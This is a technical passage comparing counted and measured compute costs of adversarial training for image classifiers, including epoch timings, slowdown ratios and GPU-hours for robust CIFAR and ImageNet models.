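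He and colleagues directly compare counted and measured savings, though on language models. One of their methods trains a small addition to a hidden layer instead of the whole network. On a model with 1.4 billion weights, they estimated 31.5% fewer operations and measured a 31.8% drop in compute time. On a model with 3 billion weights, the measured drop was only 12.7%, well short of the estimate. They attribute the shortfall to fixed overheads such as starting each operation on the GPU, synchronisation and memory access. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models* also reports a much smaller rise in training time than its estimated 66% rise in operations.

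Counting operations per image also leaves out memory. Debenedetti and colleagues note that GELU, a smooth activation function that can improve robustness, needs about 1.5 times the memory of the simpler ReLU, and that keeping a running average of the weights doubles the memory requirement. If a run no longer fits on a GPU, the researcher has to use smaller batches or more processors, and neither changes the number of operations per image.

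A FLOP count also leaves out numerical precision. GPUs usually perform 16-bit operations much faster than 32-bit ones, so the same count can correspond to very different running times. Bartoldson and colleagues state the precision when they convert operations into time. They project that matching human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 recent GPUs using TF32, a reduced-precision format. That implies about 420 trillion operations per second on each GPU. At half that speed, the same number of operations would take 6,000 years.

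An adversarial run loads and prepares each batch once, however many attack steps follow. If a standard run spends much of its time waiting for images, adding attack steps can therefore increase the running time by a smaller factor than the arithmetic. This difference disappears if data loading keeps up with the GPU.

FLOP counts are still useful for comparing runs of very different sizes. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated carbon emissions by repeatedly sampling their GPUs' power use during training. Across runs whose operation counts spanned a factor of about 100, emissions rose almost in proportion to the estimated operations, with an exponent of 0.95. Over that range, an error of 20% to 43% from how attack steps are counted would be hard to see. The error matters much more when two methods differ by less than a factor of two.

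## Timing epochs: how measured slowdowns compare with the counts

Johnson and Rim timed PGD-40 training in 2026 and found that an epoch took about 20 times as long as a standard epoch. Counting passes gives a factor of 41, and counting arithmetic gives about 28 if the attack skips the weight gradients.

The timings appear in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*. Johnson and Rim trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, in batches of 30 on an Nvidia RTX 3090. An epoch took 7.8 seconds with one attack step, 10.6 with two, 18.8 with five, 32.3 with ten, 58.0 with 20 and 110.5 with 40. They summarise these times with a straight line:

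$$T(K)\approx 5.4+2.65K\ \text{seconds}$$

The fitted line comes within about 3% of every measured time. Each attack step adds 2.65 seconds, about half of the fixed 5.4 seconds. Johnson and Rim treat this fixed time as the time for a standard epoch, but they do not report timing one separately. A line through only the two shortest runs gives 5.0 seconds at K = 0, and a slowdown factor of 22 at 40 steps. Uncertainty about the standard epoch is therefore too small to explain the difference between the measured slowdown and either prediction.

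*You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimates that training with 40 attack steps takes about 40 times as much computation as regular training, which is twice the slowdown Johnson and Rim measured. The estimate is close to the number of passes, but on Johnson and Rim's machine an attack step took only half as long as a standard training step.

### Timings on larger networks

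Shafahi and colleagues timed complete training runs of WideResNet-32-10, a slightly deeper relative of WideResNet-28-10. On CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, standard training took 811 minutes, PGD-2 training 2,053 and PGD-7 training 5,157. These times also increase linearly with the number of attack steps, K. The two adversarial runs differ by 3,104 minutes over five steps, or 621 minutes per step, and extending that line to K = 0 gives 811 minutes, the time measured for the standard run. This supports Johnson and Rim's interpretation of their fixed 5.4 seconds as a standard epoch, although the network timed here is much larger.

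On CIFAR-10, the same network took 780 minutes for standard training and 5,418 for PGD-7. PGD-7 therefore took 6.9 times as long, compared with 6.4 times on CIFAR-100, although the computation is almost identical on the two data sets. Free training gives an idea of how much such times vary by chance. Its runs make about as many passes as standard training, but across the two data sets they took from 5% less time to 5% more. Two ratios that differ by 10% may therefore reflect the same amount of computation.

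Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, timed standard and adversarial training on two V100 GPUs, using 155 epochs and the same training settings for both. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with ten attack steps increased the time from 1.1 to 6.8 hours for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, and from 2.2 to 14.7 hours for WideResNet-28-10. The times are rounded to a tenth of an hour, so the slowdown is between 5.9 and 6.5 times for ResNet-50 and between 6.5 and 6.9 times for WideResNet-28-10. Both ranges are below the 7.7 times that the arithmetic predicts.

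The gap is much wider in *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which trained ResNet-50 in batches of 128 on an RTX 4090D. A standard epoch took 19.25 seconds and an epoch with 20 attack steps took 123.85 seconds. That is 6.4 times as long, less than half the factor of 14.3 predicted from the arithmetic.

The most recent timings come from *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026), by Asante, Tetteh and colleagues. They trained PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer network, with ten attack steps on an Nvidia L40S. Total training time rose from 3.25 to 18.73 minutes on CIFAR-10, from 8.07 to 36.63 minutes on CIFAR-100, and from 64.68 to 230.21 minutes on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 downsized ImageNet images in 200 classes.

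The table compares these ratios with both predictions. Its last column gives the time for one attack step as a share of the standard time, calculated by subtracting 1 from the measured ratio and dividing by K. The predicted share is 1 from the pass count and 0.67 from the arithmetic count.

| Source | Network and data | GPU | K | K + 1 | (2K + 3)/3 | Measured ratio | Share per attack step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
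| Johnson and Rim | Small network, MNIST | RTX 3090 | 1 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.44 |
| Johnson and Rim | Small network, MNIST | RTX 3090 | 10 | 11 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 0.50 |
| Johnson and Rim | Small network, MNIST | RTX 3090 | 40 | 41 | 27.7 | 20.5 | 0.49 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | WideResNet-32-10, CIFAR-100 | Not stated | 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 0.77 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | WideResNet-32-10, CIFAR-100 | Not stated | 7 | 8 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 0.77 |
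| Shafahi and colleagues | WideResNet-32-10, CIFAR-10 | Not stated | 7 | 8 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 0.85 |
| Gupta and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 2 × V100 | 10 | 11 | 7.7 | 6.2 | 0.52 |
| Gupta and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 2 × V100 | 10 | 11 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 0.57 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | ResNet-50, data not stated | RTX 4090D | 20 | 21 | 14.3 | 6.4 | 0.27 |
| Asante and colleagues | PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | L40S | 10 | 11 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 0.48 |
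| Asante and colleagues | PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | L40S | 10 | 11 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 0.35 |
| Asante and colleagues | PreActResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | L40S | 10 | 11 | 7.7 | 3.6 | 0.26 |

Every measured ratio in the table is below K + 1, and only those from Shafahi and colleagues exceed the arithmetic prediction. The number of attack steps is a poor predictor of slowdown across set-ups. PGD-7, PGD-10 and PGD-20 training each took between six and seven times as long as standard training in at least one set-up.

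Measured times can still match the pass count closely. Wong and colleagues count each repeat of the data in free training as a separate epoch, so each of these epochs has one pass per image. They report 13.08 seconds per epoch for free training, 25.36 for single-step training and 104.94 for PGD-7 training, close to the 1:2:8 ratio of their passes. A measured ratio can also exceed K + 1. A two-step ImageNet run by Shafahi and colleagues, for which K + 1 is 3, took 3.46 times as long as a free training run that used about as many passes as a standard run.

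### How a slow standard epoch lowers the ratio

Skipping the weight gradients can lower the share per attack step to about 0.67. A share of 0.5 or 0.27 needs another explanation, most likely that the standard epoch includes time spent outside the network's passes.

Suppose the passes in a standard epoch take time U, and everything else takes time F. F includes loading and preparing the images, changing the weights once the gradients are known, and keeping the training log. Let each attack step take a times as long as U, where a is 1 if all passes take equally long and 2/3 if time follows the arithmetic. If F is the same for every K, the ratio is

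$$\frac{T(K)}{T(0)}=1+K\,\frac{aU}{F+U}$$

When F = 0, the ratio is K + 1 for a = 1 and (2K + 3)/3 for a = 2/3. It falls towards 1 as F grows.

For example, if the passes in a standard epoch take 3 seconds and each attack step adds 2 seconds per epoch, ten attack steps raise the epoch time from 3 to 23 seconds, a factor of 7.7. If the program also spends 3 seconds per epoch loading images, the times become 6 and 26 seconds and the factor drops to 4.3, although the attack still adds 20 seconds.

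Many programs load the next batch while the GPU is still working on the current one. If loading takes 6 seconds per epoch in the same example, the standard epoch takes 6 seconds because the GPU has to wait for images. Loading adds nothing to the adversarial epoch, which still takes 23 seconds, because each batch is ready before the GPU needs it. The ratio is then 3.8.

A fitted line would also be misleading in this second case, because it would give 3 seconds for a standard epoch, the time the passes take, when a real one would take 6. If loading had slowed standard training in Johnson and Rim's set-up, their true ratio would be even lower than 20. The CIFAR-100 times from Shafahi and colleagues show no sign of this, because their measured standard run lies on the line.

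A newer GPU, or 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, shortens the network's passes but does little to speed up image preparation on the CPU. If nothing else changes, adversarial and standard runs both become faster and the ratio between their times falls, as it does when loading is slower.

### Likely causes in each set-up

None of these papers breaks its times down by cause, so the explanations below are inferred from the set-ups. The formula helps to narrow them down. For a measured share s, the fraction of the standard epoch spent outside the passes is 1 − s/a, which gives a lower estimate when a is 2/3 and an upper estimate when a is 1.

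For Johnson and Rim's network, this comes to between 26% and 51% of a standard epoch. With a batch size of 30, an epoch has 2,000 batches, so each attack step takes 1.3 milliseconds, and the fixed work takes 2.7 milliseconds per batch. With such a small network and batch, the GPU may spend much of its time starting operations that are too small to keep it busy. Johnson and Rim also train their standard model with Adam, a method that keeps two running averages for every weight. One layer alone has about 6.4 million weights (6,272 × 1,024). Adam reads and rewrites all of them once per batch, whether the attack has one step or 40.

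The two networks that Gupta and colleagues timed are useful to compare because they ran on the same machine with the same images. The larger network, WideResNet-28-10, has a higher share per attack step than ResNet-50, 0.57 compared with 0.52. This would be expected if both runs had a similar fixed overhead, which matters less when the passes take longer. With a = 2/3, the time outside the passes is about 6 seconds per epoch for ResNet-50 and 8 for WideResNet-28-10, a difference that rounding could explain.

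Their use of two GPUs may also make attack steps relatively fast. If the program divides each batch between the GPUs, it has to combine their weight gradients before every weight update. An attack step that skips the weight gradients avoids this work, because each GPU needs only the gradients for its own images.

The low ratio in *Ignition Phase* would require a much larger fixed cost. The 20 attack steps add 104.6 seconds, or 5.2 seconds each. With a = 2/3, the passes in a standard epoch should take about 8 of its 19.25 seconds. That leaves 11 seconds unexplained, or 14 with a = 1.

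The choice of network may be part of the reason. Wang, Liu and colleagues took ResNet-50 from torchvision, PyTorch's image library, and changed only its last layer. That version is meant for ImageNet pictures, usually 224 pixels wide, and its first layers reduce the width and height to a quarter. A CIFAR image is 32 pixels wide, so the first of the network's four main stages works on an 8 by 8 grid and the later stages on smaller ones. Passes over such small grids take little arithmetic, and the RTX 4090D is a fast GPU, so the random flips and crops that prepare the images could easily take longer than the passes.

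They also used Adam, but the weight updates alone are unlikely to explain the gap. If the timings are for CIFAR images, an epoch has 391 updates, and each would have to take about 29 milliseconds to add up to 11 seconds. That is very slow for a network with roughly 24 million weights on such a GPU.

Shafahi and colleagues, by contrast, had slow standard epochs because the network itself took a long time to run. They used the training settings of Mądry and colleagues. If those settings included the 205 epochs, a standard epoch took nearly four minutes, and a few seconds of image loading would hardly affect the ratio. Their shares of 0.77 to 0.85 are higher than 0.67, which could mean that an attack step reduces time by less than it reduces arithmetic, because the layers that FLOP counts leave out also take time.

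### Runs that may not match

A ratio of total running times is meaningful only if both runs have the same number of epochs and otherwise similar settings. Gupta and colleagues state that their runs do. Asante and colleagues give neither the number of epochs nor the batch size for their timed runs, and something seems to have changed between data sets, judging by their figures.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of training images and the same image size, so the same training should take about as long on both. In the ten-step runs by Gupta and colleagues, ResNet-50 took 6.8 hours on one and 6.9 on the other. In Pan and Yao's *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compared more than 20 training methods in a single codebase, PGD training took 6,954 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 6,724 on CIFAR-100. But in the runs by Asante and colleagues, standard training took 2.5 times as long on CIFAR-100 as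 on CIFAR-10, and PGD training took twice as long.

Different numbers of epochs could explain this only if the number changed by a different factor for standard and PGD training. Doubling both would have left the ratio at 5.8, but it fell to 4.5. A delay that affected standard training more could also explain the drop. On Tiny-ImageNet, where the ratio is lowest, the time for standard training varied by about 4% between repeated runs, compared with 0.4% for PGD training. Delays in reading the images may be the reason, but this is weak evidence.

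The unexplained difference affects the measured time saving from the method that Asante and colleagues propose, which attacks only the images whose classification seems least stable. With a fifth of the images attacked, the method took 16.13 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 15.95 on CIFAR-100. The saving over full PGD training was 14% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on CIFAR-100, because the PGD run used for comparison took twice as long on CIFAR-100. Based on the number of passes, the saving would be 73% on both, before adding the work of choosing the images.

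### Using a timing on another machine

A 40-step epoch should take about 110 seconds with Johnson and Rim's code on an RTX 3090. Neither the pass count nor the arithmetic gives that time or a reliable estimate of the slowdown in that set-up.

The same timing is much less useful for other machines and programs. Gupta and colleagues also ran 40-step training on MNIST, using a single V100. Their 80 epochs took 2.2 hours, or 99 seconds each, only 10% less than Johnson and Rim's epochs. Gupta's network has half as many filters in each convolutional layer, so it needs far less arithmetic. The GPU, the batch size and the code must have offset most of the time this saved.

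Which of two methods is faster can even depend on the dataset. Pan and Yao timed GradAlign, a single-step method with an extra term that keeps the gradients at neighbouring points similar. It took less time than PGD training on CIFAR-10 (5,612 seconds compared with 6,954) but more on Tiny-ImageNet (35,944 seconds compared with 28,575), although both methods again ran for 100 epochs in the same codebase.

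Their benchmark also shows why a measured ratio should be reported with the number of attack steps. PGD training took 3.5 times as long as single-step training on CIFAR-10, but Pan and Yao do not state K. By arithmetic, seven steps would take 3.4 times as long as one, which is close to the measured ratio. Ten steps would take 4.6 times as long, which could also be consistent with the measurement if the runs had substantial fixed overhead. A time for standard training could settle the question, but the benchmark does not include one.

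An experiment can also use hardware differently from how the method would run in practice. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) studies training by several cooperating agents, but simulates them all on one GPU instead of giving each its own. In this setup, decentralised training, which has no central coordinator, took longer per epoch than centralised training on the same type of GPU. The authors list the times for reference and warn against using them to compare the two systems.

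The exact ratio of adversarial to standard epoch time hardly matters for some decisions. Wang, Liu and colleagues save time by replacing the first epochs of adversarial training with standard ones. If a fraction q of the epochs is standard and the ratio is R, the saving is q(1 − 1/R). Replacing 20 of 100 epochs saves 17% at their measured ratio of 6.4, and would save 19% if the ratio were 21. The ratio matters much more to someone deciding whether a 20-step run will fit into a day.

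In that case, two short trials on the machine itself, with different values of K, are better than a published ratio. Running time is nearly linear in K, so the trials give both the fixed time and the time per attack step. Extrapolating from Johnson and Rim's one-step and ten-step epochs gives 114 seconds for a 40-step epoch, about 3% more than the 110.5 seconds they measured.

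## GPU-hours reported for robust CIFAR models

The WideResNet that Mądry and colleagues trained with seven-step adversarial training has at least three published training times. Shafahi and colleagues report about four days on an Nvidia Titan X, or 96 GPU-hours. Their results table lists 5,418 minutes, or 90 hours, for the same kind of training. Wong and colleagues ran the public code on their own hardware and measured 4,965.71 minutes, or 83 hours.

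These figures agree to within about 16%, so 205 epochs of PGD-7 training on this network took between three and four days on a single GPU of the time. They may not be three separate measurements, because 5,418 minutes is 3.8 days and "about four days" could be the same run, rounded. Shafahi and colleagues don't name a GPU alongside the 5,418-minute figure. Wong and colleagues used an RTX 2080 Ti for their own CIFAR-10 experiments and probably for this run too, but they don't specifically link it to this run.

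The accuracy beside each time comes from a different training run from the one timed. Shafahi and colleagues tested the network released by Mądry and colleagues and found 45.84% robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack. Wong and colleagues copied 45.80% from the original paper. Neither group reports the accuracy of the network it trained in the listed time.

The second set of hardware also changed the relative training times of two methods. Wong and colleagues re-ran the free-training code as well, and it took 674 minutes, 14% less than the 785 that Shafahi and colleagues had reported. The time for PGD-7 fell by 8%, so PGD-7 took 6.9 times as long as free training on the first set of hardware and 7.4 times as long on the second.

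### Longer runs on larger networks

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) lists the leading earlier CIFAR-10 models. Those trained only on the original images ran for 110 to 200 epochs and reached at most 57.14% accuracy under AutoAttack. Training such models for longer often lowered their accuracy on attacked test images even as the training loss kept improving, a problem called robust overfitting.

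Synthetic images from diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, made longer training runs worthwhile. In 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues trained for 800 epochs with a million such images, and Gowal and colleagues trained for 2,000 epochs with 100 million. Both groups used WideResNet-70-16, which has 70 layers, each 16 times as wide as in the basic design. It has 267 million weights and takes about seven times as much arithmetic per image as WideResNet-28-10.

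Wang, Pang and colleagues count 50,000 images as one epoch, of which 20% to 30% are original photographs and the rest are synthetic. An epoch therefore takes the same time whether the synthetic images come from a set of one million or 50 million, and the training time depends on the network and the number of epochs. The reported hours exclude the computation used to generate the synthetic images.

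Wang, Pang and colleagues trained WideResNet-70-16 on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, at 9.93 minutes per epoch. Their best run lasted 2,000 epochs, or about 331 hours (2,650 GPU-hours), and reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. WideResNet-28-10 took 3.45 minutes per epoch on four A100s, or about 552 GPU-hours for 2,400 epochs, and reached 67.31%. The larger network used almost five times as many GPU-hours and was 3.4 percentage points more accurate.

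The comparison in that paper gives no hours for the two 2021 runs. At the same time per epoch, the 800 epochs of Rebuffi and colleagues would take about 1,060 A100-hours and the 2,000 epochs of Gowal and colleagues about 2,650. These are estimates for that hardware, not the hours the runs actually used. The runs reached 64.20% and 66.11% robust accuracy. The best run by Wang, Pang and colleagues used the same network, batch size and number of epochs as the run by Gowal and colleagues, and scored 4.6 points higher, mainly because it used a better diffusion model.

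### Converting the largest run into GPU-hours

Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% robust accuracy with WideResNet-94-16, which has 366 million weights. They trained it on 500 million images, equivalent to 10,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 epochs, drawn from 300 million unique synthetic images and the original photographs. They don't report the hardware or hours for their own runs, but mention that a 12-hour job limit interrupted training.

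They do give a formula for the arithmetic. The number of operations is about 7,822 times the number of weights times the number of training images, and this was never more than 1% off in their runs. The factor of 7,822 includes the 27 forward units of a ten-step TRADES update. For the best model, it gives

$$7822\times(3.66\times10^{8})\times(5\times10^{8})\approx1.43\times10^{21}\ \text{operations}$$

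Their projection for matching human accuracy implied a speed of about 420 trillion operations per second on each GPU, at which the run takes 3.4 million seconds, or roughly 950 GPU-hours. (Rounding the operation count down to 10²¹ gives 660.) If 420 trillion is the peak speed, the 30% to 75% utilisation that Epoch AI measured raises the 950-hour estimate to between 1,260 and 3,160 GPU-hours.

Even the upper figure is probably too low. By the same formula, the best run of Wang, Pang and colleagues took 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations. It used 2,650 A100-hours, so each GPU averaged 22 trillion operations per second, about a nineteenth of the speed assumed in the projection. At 22 trillion operations per second, the WideResNet-94-16 run would take about 18,000 A100-hours.

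The projection was for newer GPUs, such as the H100. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports about two minutes per epoch on four H100s for CIFAR runs that follow a similar recipe. An epoch took 3.45 minutes on four A100s, so the H100 runs were about 1.7 times as fast, even though they also trained the classifier to match a diffusion model's internal features. Dividing 18,000 A100-hours by 1.7 gives a little over 10,000 H100-hours. This figure is rough, because the two-minute epochs may not all come from WideResNet-28-10, but it is more credible than 950 because it is based on measured training speeds.

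### The strongest recent models

Stalder and colleagues report higher accuracy from a much shorter run. Their classifier adds random noise to each image and then smooths the image with an edge-preserving filter. With this preprocessing, a WideResNet-82-12 reached 74.32% under AutoAttack after 3,000 epochs. Training took about 20 days on eight Quadro RTX 6000s, or about 3,840 GPU-hours.

The random noise makes the 74.32% hard to compare with other results. An attack that computes a gradient under one sample of the noise may fail when the classifier draws another. A version of AutoAttack that averages over several samples lowered the accuracy to 73.00%, below the 73.71% of Bartoldson and colleagues. Huang and colleagues note that RobustBench excludes defences that depend on randomness at test time, because attacks designed for such defences often succeed.

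Stalder and colleagues say that training their model took about 35% as much arithmetic as training the previous best model. Their own figures suggest about 15%, since the run had 30% as many epochs and the network takes about half as much arithmetic per image.

They also trained WideResNet-28-10 in about seven days on four RTX 3090s, or 672 GPU-hours. They do not specify whether this run lasted 400 or 2,400 epochs, but 2,400 is more likely. At that length, each GPU would have performed 14 trillion operations per second, close to the 15 trillion of their largest run. At 400 epochs, it would have performed only 2 trillion.

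With the preprocessing, the 2,400-epoch network reached 73.08%, and 70.9% under the averaging attack. Without it, the same network reached 64.40%, although Wang, Pang and colleagues had reported 67.31% for the same number of epochs and synthetic images. Stalder and colleagues could not explain why their reproductions scored lower. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since five shorter runs by Wang, Pang and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.12 points.

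### Robust models in minutes or hours

Matching the robustness that Mądry and colleagues reached takes much less compute than they used. Wong and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 with seven attack steps to 45% robust accuracy in 17.49 minutes on one RTX 2080 Ti. This was 284 times faster than their re-run of the original code, which also used seven steps. The number of epochs fell from 205 to 10, a factor of 20.5. The time per epoch fell from 1,456 to 105 seconds, a factor of 13.9, because the network was smaller and much of the arithmetic used 16-bit numbers. A longer run of 68.8 minutes reached 50.69%.

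*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent times for ten-step training. On an RTX 4090, an epoch of TRADES took 0.024 GPU-hours with ResNet-18 and 0.161 with WideResNet-28-10. The paper's method, HICAT, also trains on images altered to make the classifier more confident, and discourages the classifier from relying on misleading backgrounds. An epoch of HICAT took 0.029 GPU-hours with ResNet-18 and 0.176 with WideResNet-28-10, or 2.9 and 17.6 GPU-hours over 100 epochs. The HICAT models reached 50.25% and 54.56% accuracy under AutoAttack, respectively.

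On WideResNet-28-10, HICAT takes only 9% longer than TRADES, although it searches for a second perturbation of each image. A ten-step search would add about 20 forward units to the 27 that TRADES uses. HICAT may use fewer steps for this search, or processing both versions of an image together may use the GPU more efficiently.

Luo and colleagues also claim to come close to the accuracy of much longer runs. Their WideResNet-70-16 reached 62.17% after 100 epochs with 200,000 synthetic images. They list Gowal and colleagues' 2,000-epoch model at 62.20%, but Wang, Pang and colleagues list what appears to be that same 2,000-epoch model at 66.11%. If the higher figure is right, the shorter run lost about four points of accuracy.

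### Prices side by side

Where a source gives only the time per epoch, the GPU-hours in this table are that time multiplied by the number of epochs. The last row is an estimate from the operation count.

| Model | K | Hardware | GPU-hours | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, Wong and colleagues | 7 | 1 × RTX 2080 Ti | 0.3 | 45% | PGD, 50 steps, 10 restarts |
| PreActResNet-18, longer run, Wong and colleagues | 7 | 1 × RTX 2080 Ti | 1.1 | 50.69% | PGD, 50 steps, 10 restarts |
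| ResNet-18, Luo and colleagues | 10 | 1 × RTX 4090 | 2.9 | 50.25% | AutoAttack |
| WideResNet-28-10, Luo and colleagues | 10 | 1 × RTX 4090 | 17.6 | 54.56% | AutoAttack |
| WideResNet of Mądry and colleagues | 7 | Titan X, or not stated | 83 to 96 | 45.8% (separate run) | PGD, 20 steps |
| WideResNet-28-10, Wang, Pang and colleagues | 10 | 4 × A100 | 552 | 67.31% | AutoAttack |
| WideResNet-28-10 with preprocessing, Stalder and colleagues | 10 | 4 × RTX 3090 | 672 (probably 2,400 epochs) | 73.08%; 70.9% with averaging | AutoAttack |
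| WideResNet-70-16, Wang, Pang and colleagues | 10 | 8 × A100 | 2,650 | 70.69% | AutoAttack |
| WideResNet-82-12 with preprocessing, Stalder and colleagues | 10 | 8 × RTX 6000 | 3,840 | 74.32%; 73.00% with averaging | AutoAttack |
| WideResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 10 | Not disclosed | 950 to 18,000 (estimated) | 73.71% | AutoAttack |

The PGD and AutoAttack accuracies are not directly comparable. Luo and colleagues measured 61.11% accuracy for their WideResNet-28-10 under 50-step PGD but 54.56% under AutoAttack. Wong and colleagues' two networks would probably also score lower under AutoAttack, so the network in the third row may be more robust than the one in the second, despite its lower percentage.

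### Why there is no single price

The number of attack steps accounts for almost none of the range of GPU-hours in the table. The runs with seven steps took 0.3 to 96 GPU-hours, and those with ten steps took 2.9 to several thousand. Network size and the number of epochs matter far more, and both depend on how much robustness the researchers want. Training a model to about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack takes three hours on one RTX 4090. The models above 70% took hundreds or thousands of GPU-hours. Bartoldson and colleagues needed about seven times as much arithmetic as Wang, Pang and colleagues to gain three percentage points.

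Runs that need the same amount of arithmetic can take different numbers of GPU-hours. By the operation count, the largest run of Stalder and colleagues and the largest of Wang, Pang and colleagues each took 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations, but the Stalder run used 45% more GPU-hours, on older RTX 6000s. In the re-run by Wong and colleagues, the GPU did even less arithmetic per hour. If the network needed as much arithmetic per image as WideResNet-28-10, the GPU performed between 6 and 9 trillion operations per second, depending on whether the attack computed weight gradients. The RTX 4090 of Luo and colleagues performed about 24 trillion per second with TRADES.

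Models trained with the same amount of arithmetic can also differ in accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNet-82-8 with about the same 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations as Wang, Pang and colleagues and reached 71.59% accuracy, 0.9 points higher. Their network had less than a third as many weights and trained on more than three times as many images. The GPU-hours needed to reach a given accuracy therefore depend on the network, training recipe and GPU model, and on the attack used to measure that accuracy.

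## GPU-hours reported for robust ImageNet models

ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR, and networks usually process them at 224 by 224 pixels, which is 49 times as many pixels per image. In *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?*, Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018) forecast that PGD training on ImageNet would take more than 1,500 days (36,000 GPU-hours) on one Nvidia TITAN GPU. They called this infeasible and proposed a method that needs no attacks during training.

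Zheng and colleagues based their forecast on a ten-step attack on the 50,000 ImageNet test images, which took about two hours. They assumed that training would need 100 times as many attacked images as a CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues had trained on 128 × 70,000 images. The factor of 100 allowed for ImageNet's size and resolution. Attacking the resulting 896 million images would take as long as attacking the test set 17,920 times, or 35,840 hours.

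The factor of 100 is too high. It assumes a run of about 700 epochs, and it counts the higher resolution twice, because the two-hour measurement already used ImageNet images. At the measured speed, the attacks for 110 epochs would take about 5,600 GPU-hours, which is close to what other groups reported for real runs at the time.

### The first multi-step runs

Kannan and colleagues, whose attack code Zheng and colleagues used, had already trained an ImageNet network with ten attack steps. Training took about six days on 53 P100s, or 53 × 144 = 7,632 GPU-hours. Three of the GPUs were backups, so the other 50 account for 7,200 of those hours. Kannan and colleagues also tried letting the GPUs update the weights without waiting for one another, but training converged poorly because the gradients were out of date.

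Xie and colleagues trained with 30 attack steps for 110 epochs on 128 V100s. Their ResNet-101 took 38 hours, or 4,864 GPU-hours, and their ResNet-152 took 52 hours, or 6,656 GPU-hours.

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, kept the 30 steps and 110 epochs but gave every training image its own ε, which grows when attacks on that image fail and shrinks when they succeed. Their ResNet-101 took 9,984 GPU-hours to train, about twice as many as Xie and colleagues' ResNet-101. Choosing ε explains part of the difference, because after 30 warm-up epochs the program runs up to two additional ten-step attacks on each batch, which adds at most 47% to the run's total passes. The rest probably comes from the software or the machines, since the two groups used different training frameworks. However, Balaji and colleagues ran their attacks in 16-bit precision,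 which should have saved time.

Shafahi and colleagues trained on a single workstation with four P100 GPUs. Free training with four repeats took 3,016 minutes, and PGD training with two steps took 10,435 minutes.

| Run | Attack in training | ε, in levels out of 255 | GPUs × hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, Zheng and colleagues | 10 steps | Not stated | 1 TITAN × 36,000 | 36,000 |
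| Inception-v3, Kannan and colleagues | 10 steps, targeted | Up to 16 in tests | 53 P100 × 144 | 7,632 |
| ResNet-101, Xie and colleagues | 30 steps, targeted | 16 | 128 V100 × 38 | 4,864 |
| ResNet-152, Xie and colleagues | 30 steps, targeted | 16 | 128 V100 × 52 | 6,656 |
| ResNet-50, Balaji and colleagues | 30 steps, targeted | Varies by image | 64 V100 × 92 | 5,888 |
| ResNet-101, Balaji and colleagues | 30 steps, targeted | Varies by image | 128 GPUs × 78 | 9,984 |
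| ResNet-152, Balaji and colleagues | 30 steps, targeted | Varies by image | 128 GPUs × 94 | 12,032 |
| ResNet-50, free training, Shafahi and colleagues | 4 repeats, untargeted | 4 | 4 P100 × 50.3 | 201 |
| ResNet-50, PGD-2, Shafahi and colleagues | 2 steps, untargeted | 4 | 4 P100 × 173.9 | 696 |

The runs in the table trained networks for different kinds of robustness, so the table does not rank the methods. A targeted attack pushes each picture towards one particular wrong class, often chosen at random, and fails if the network picks any other class. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, which is much easier on ImageNet because many classes are similar, such as related breeds of dog. Kannan and colleagues preferred targeted attacks because mistaking one breed for another did not seem to them a meaningful failure.

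Balaji and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a fixed ε of 16 and tested it with targeted attacks, which lowered its accuracy from 50.99% to 50.89% at ε = 4 and to 35.82% at ε = 16. An untargeted attack at ε = 4 lowered the accuracy of Shafahi and colleagues' two-step ResNet-50 from 64.1% to 36.3%. The two results near 36% are not equivalent, because the attacks differed in both ε and whether they were targeted.

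The GPU-hours also come from different processors. Shafahi and colleagues used P100s, which do less work per hour than V100s, so the drop from thousands of GPU-hours to hundreds would be larger on the same chip. Most of the drop comes from the number of passes. The 30-step runs made 110 × 31 = 3,410 passes per image. If the two-step run lasted the 92 nominal epochs that Wong and colleagues list for free training, it made 92 × 3 = 276, about a twelfth as many. Network size also contributes, since ResNet-50 is smaller than ResNet-101.

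### Why two steps took 3.46 times as long as free training

PGD-2 training took 3.46 times as long as free training in the measured runs. It should take 3 times as long based on the number of forward-backward passes, or 2.3 to 3 times as long based on the number of arithmetic operations, depending on whether the attack computes weight gradients.

Slow image loading could explain the excess. Free training with four repeats loads only a quarter as many batches as a PGD-2 run of the same nominal length. Suppose loading a batch takes f times as long as one pass, and the program loads and computes in turn. The ratio is then

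$$\frac{3+f}{1+f/4}$$

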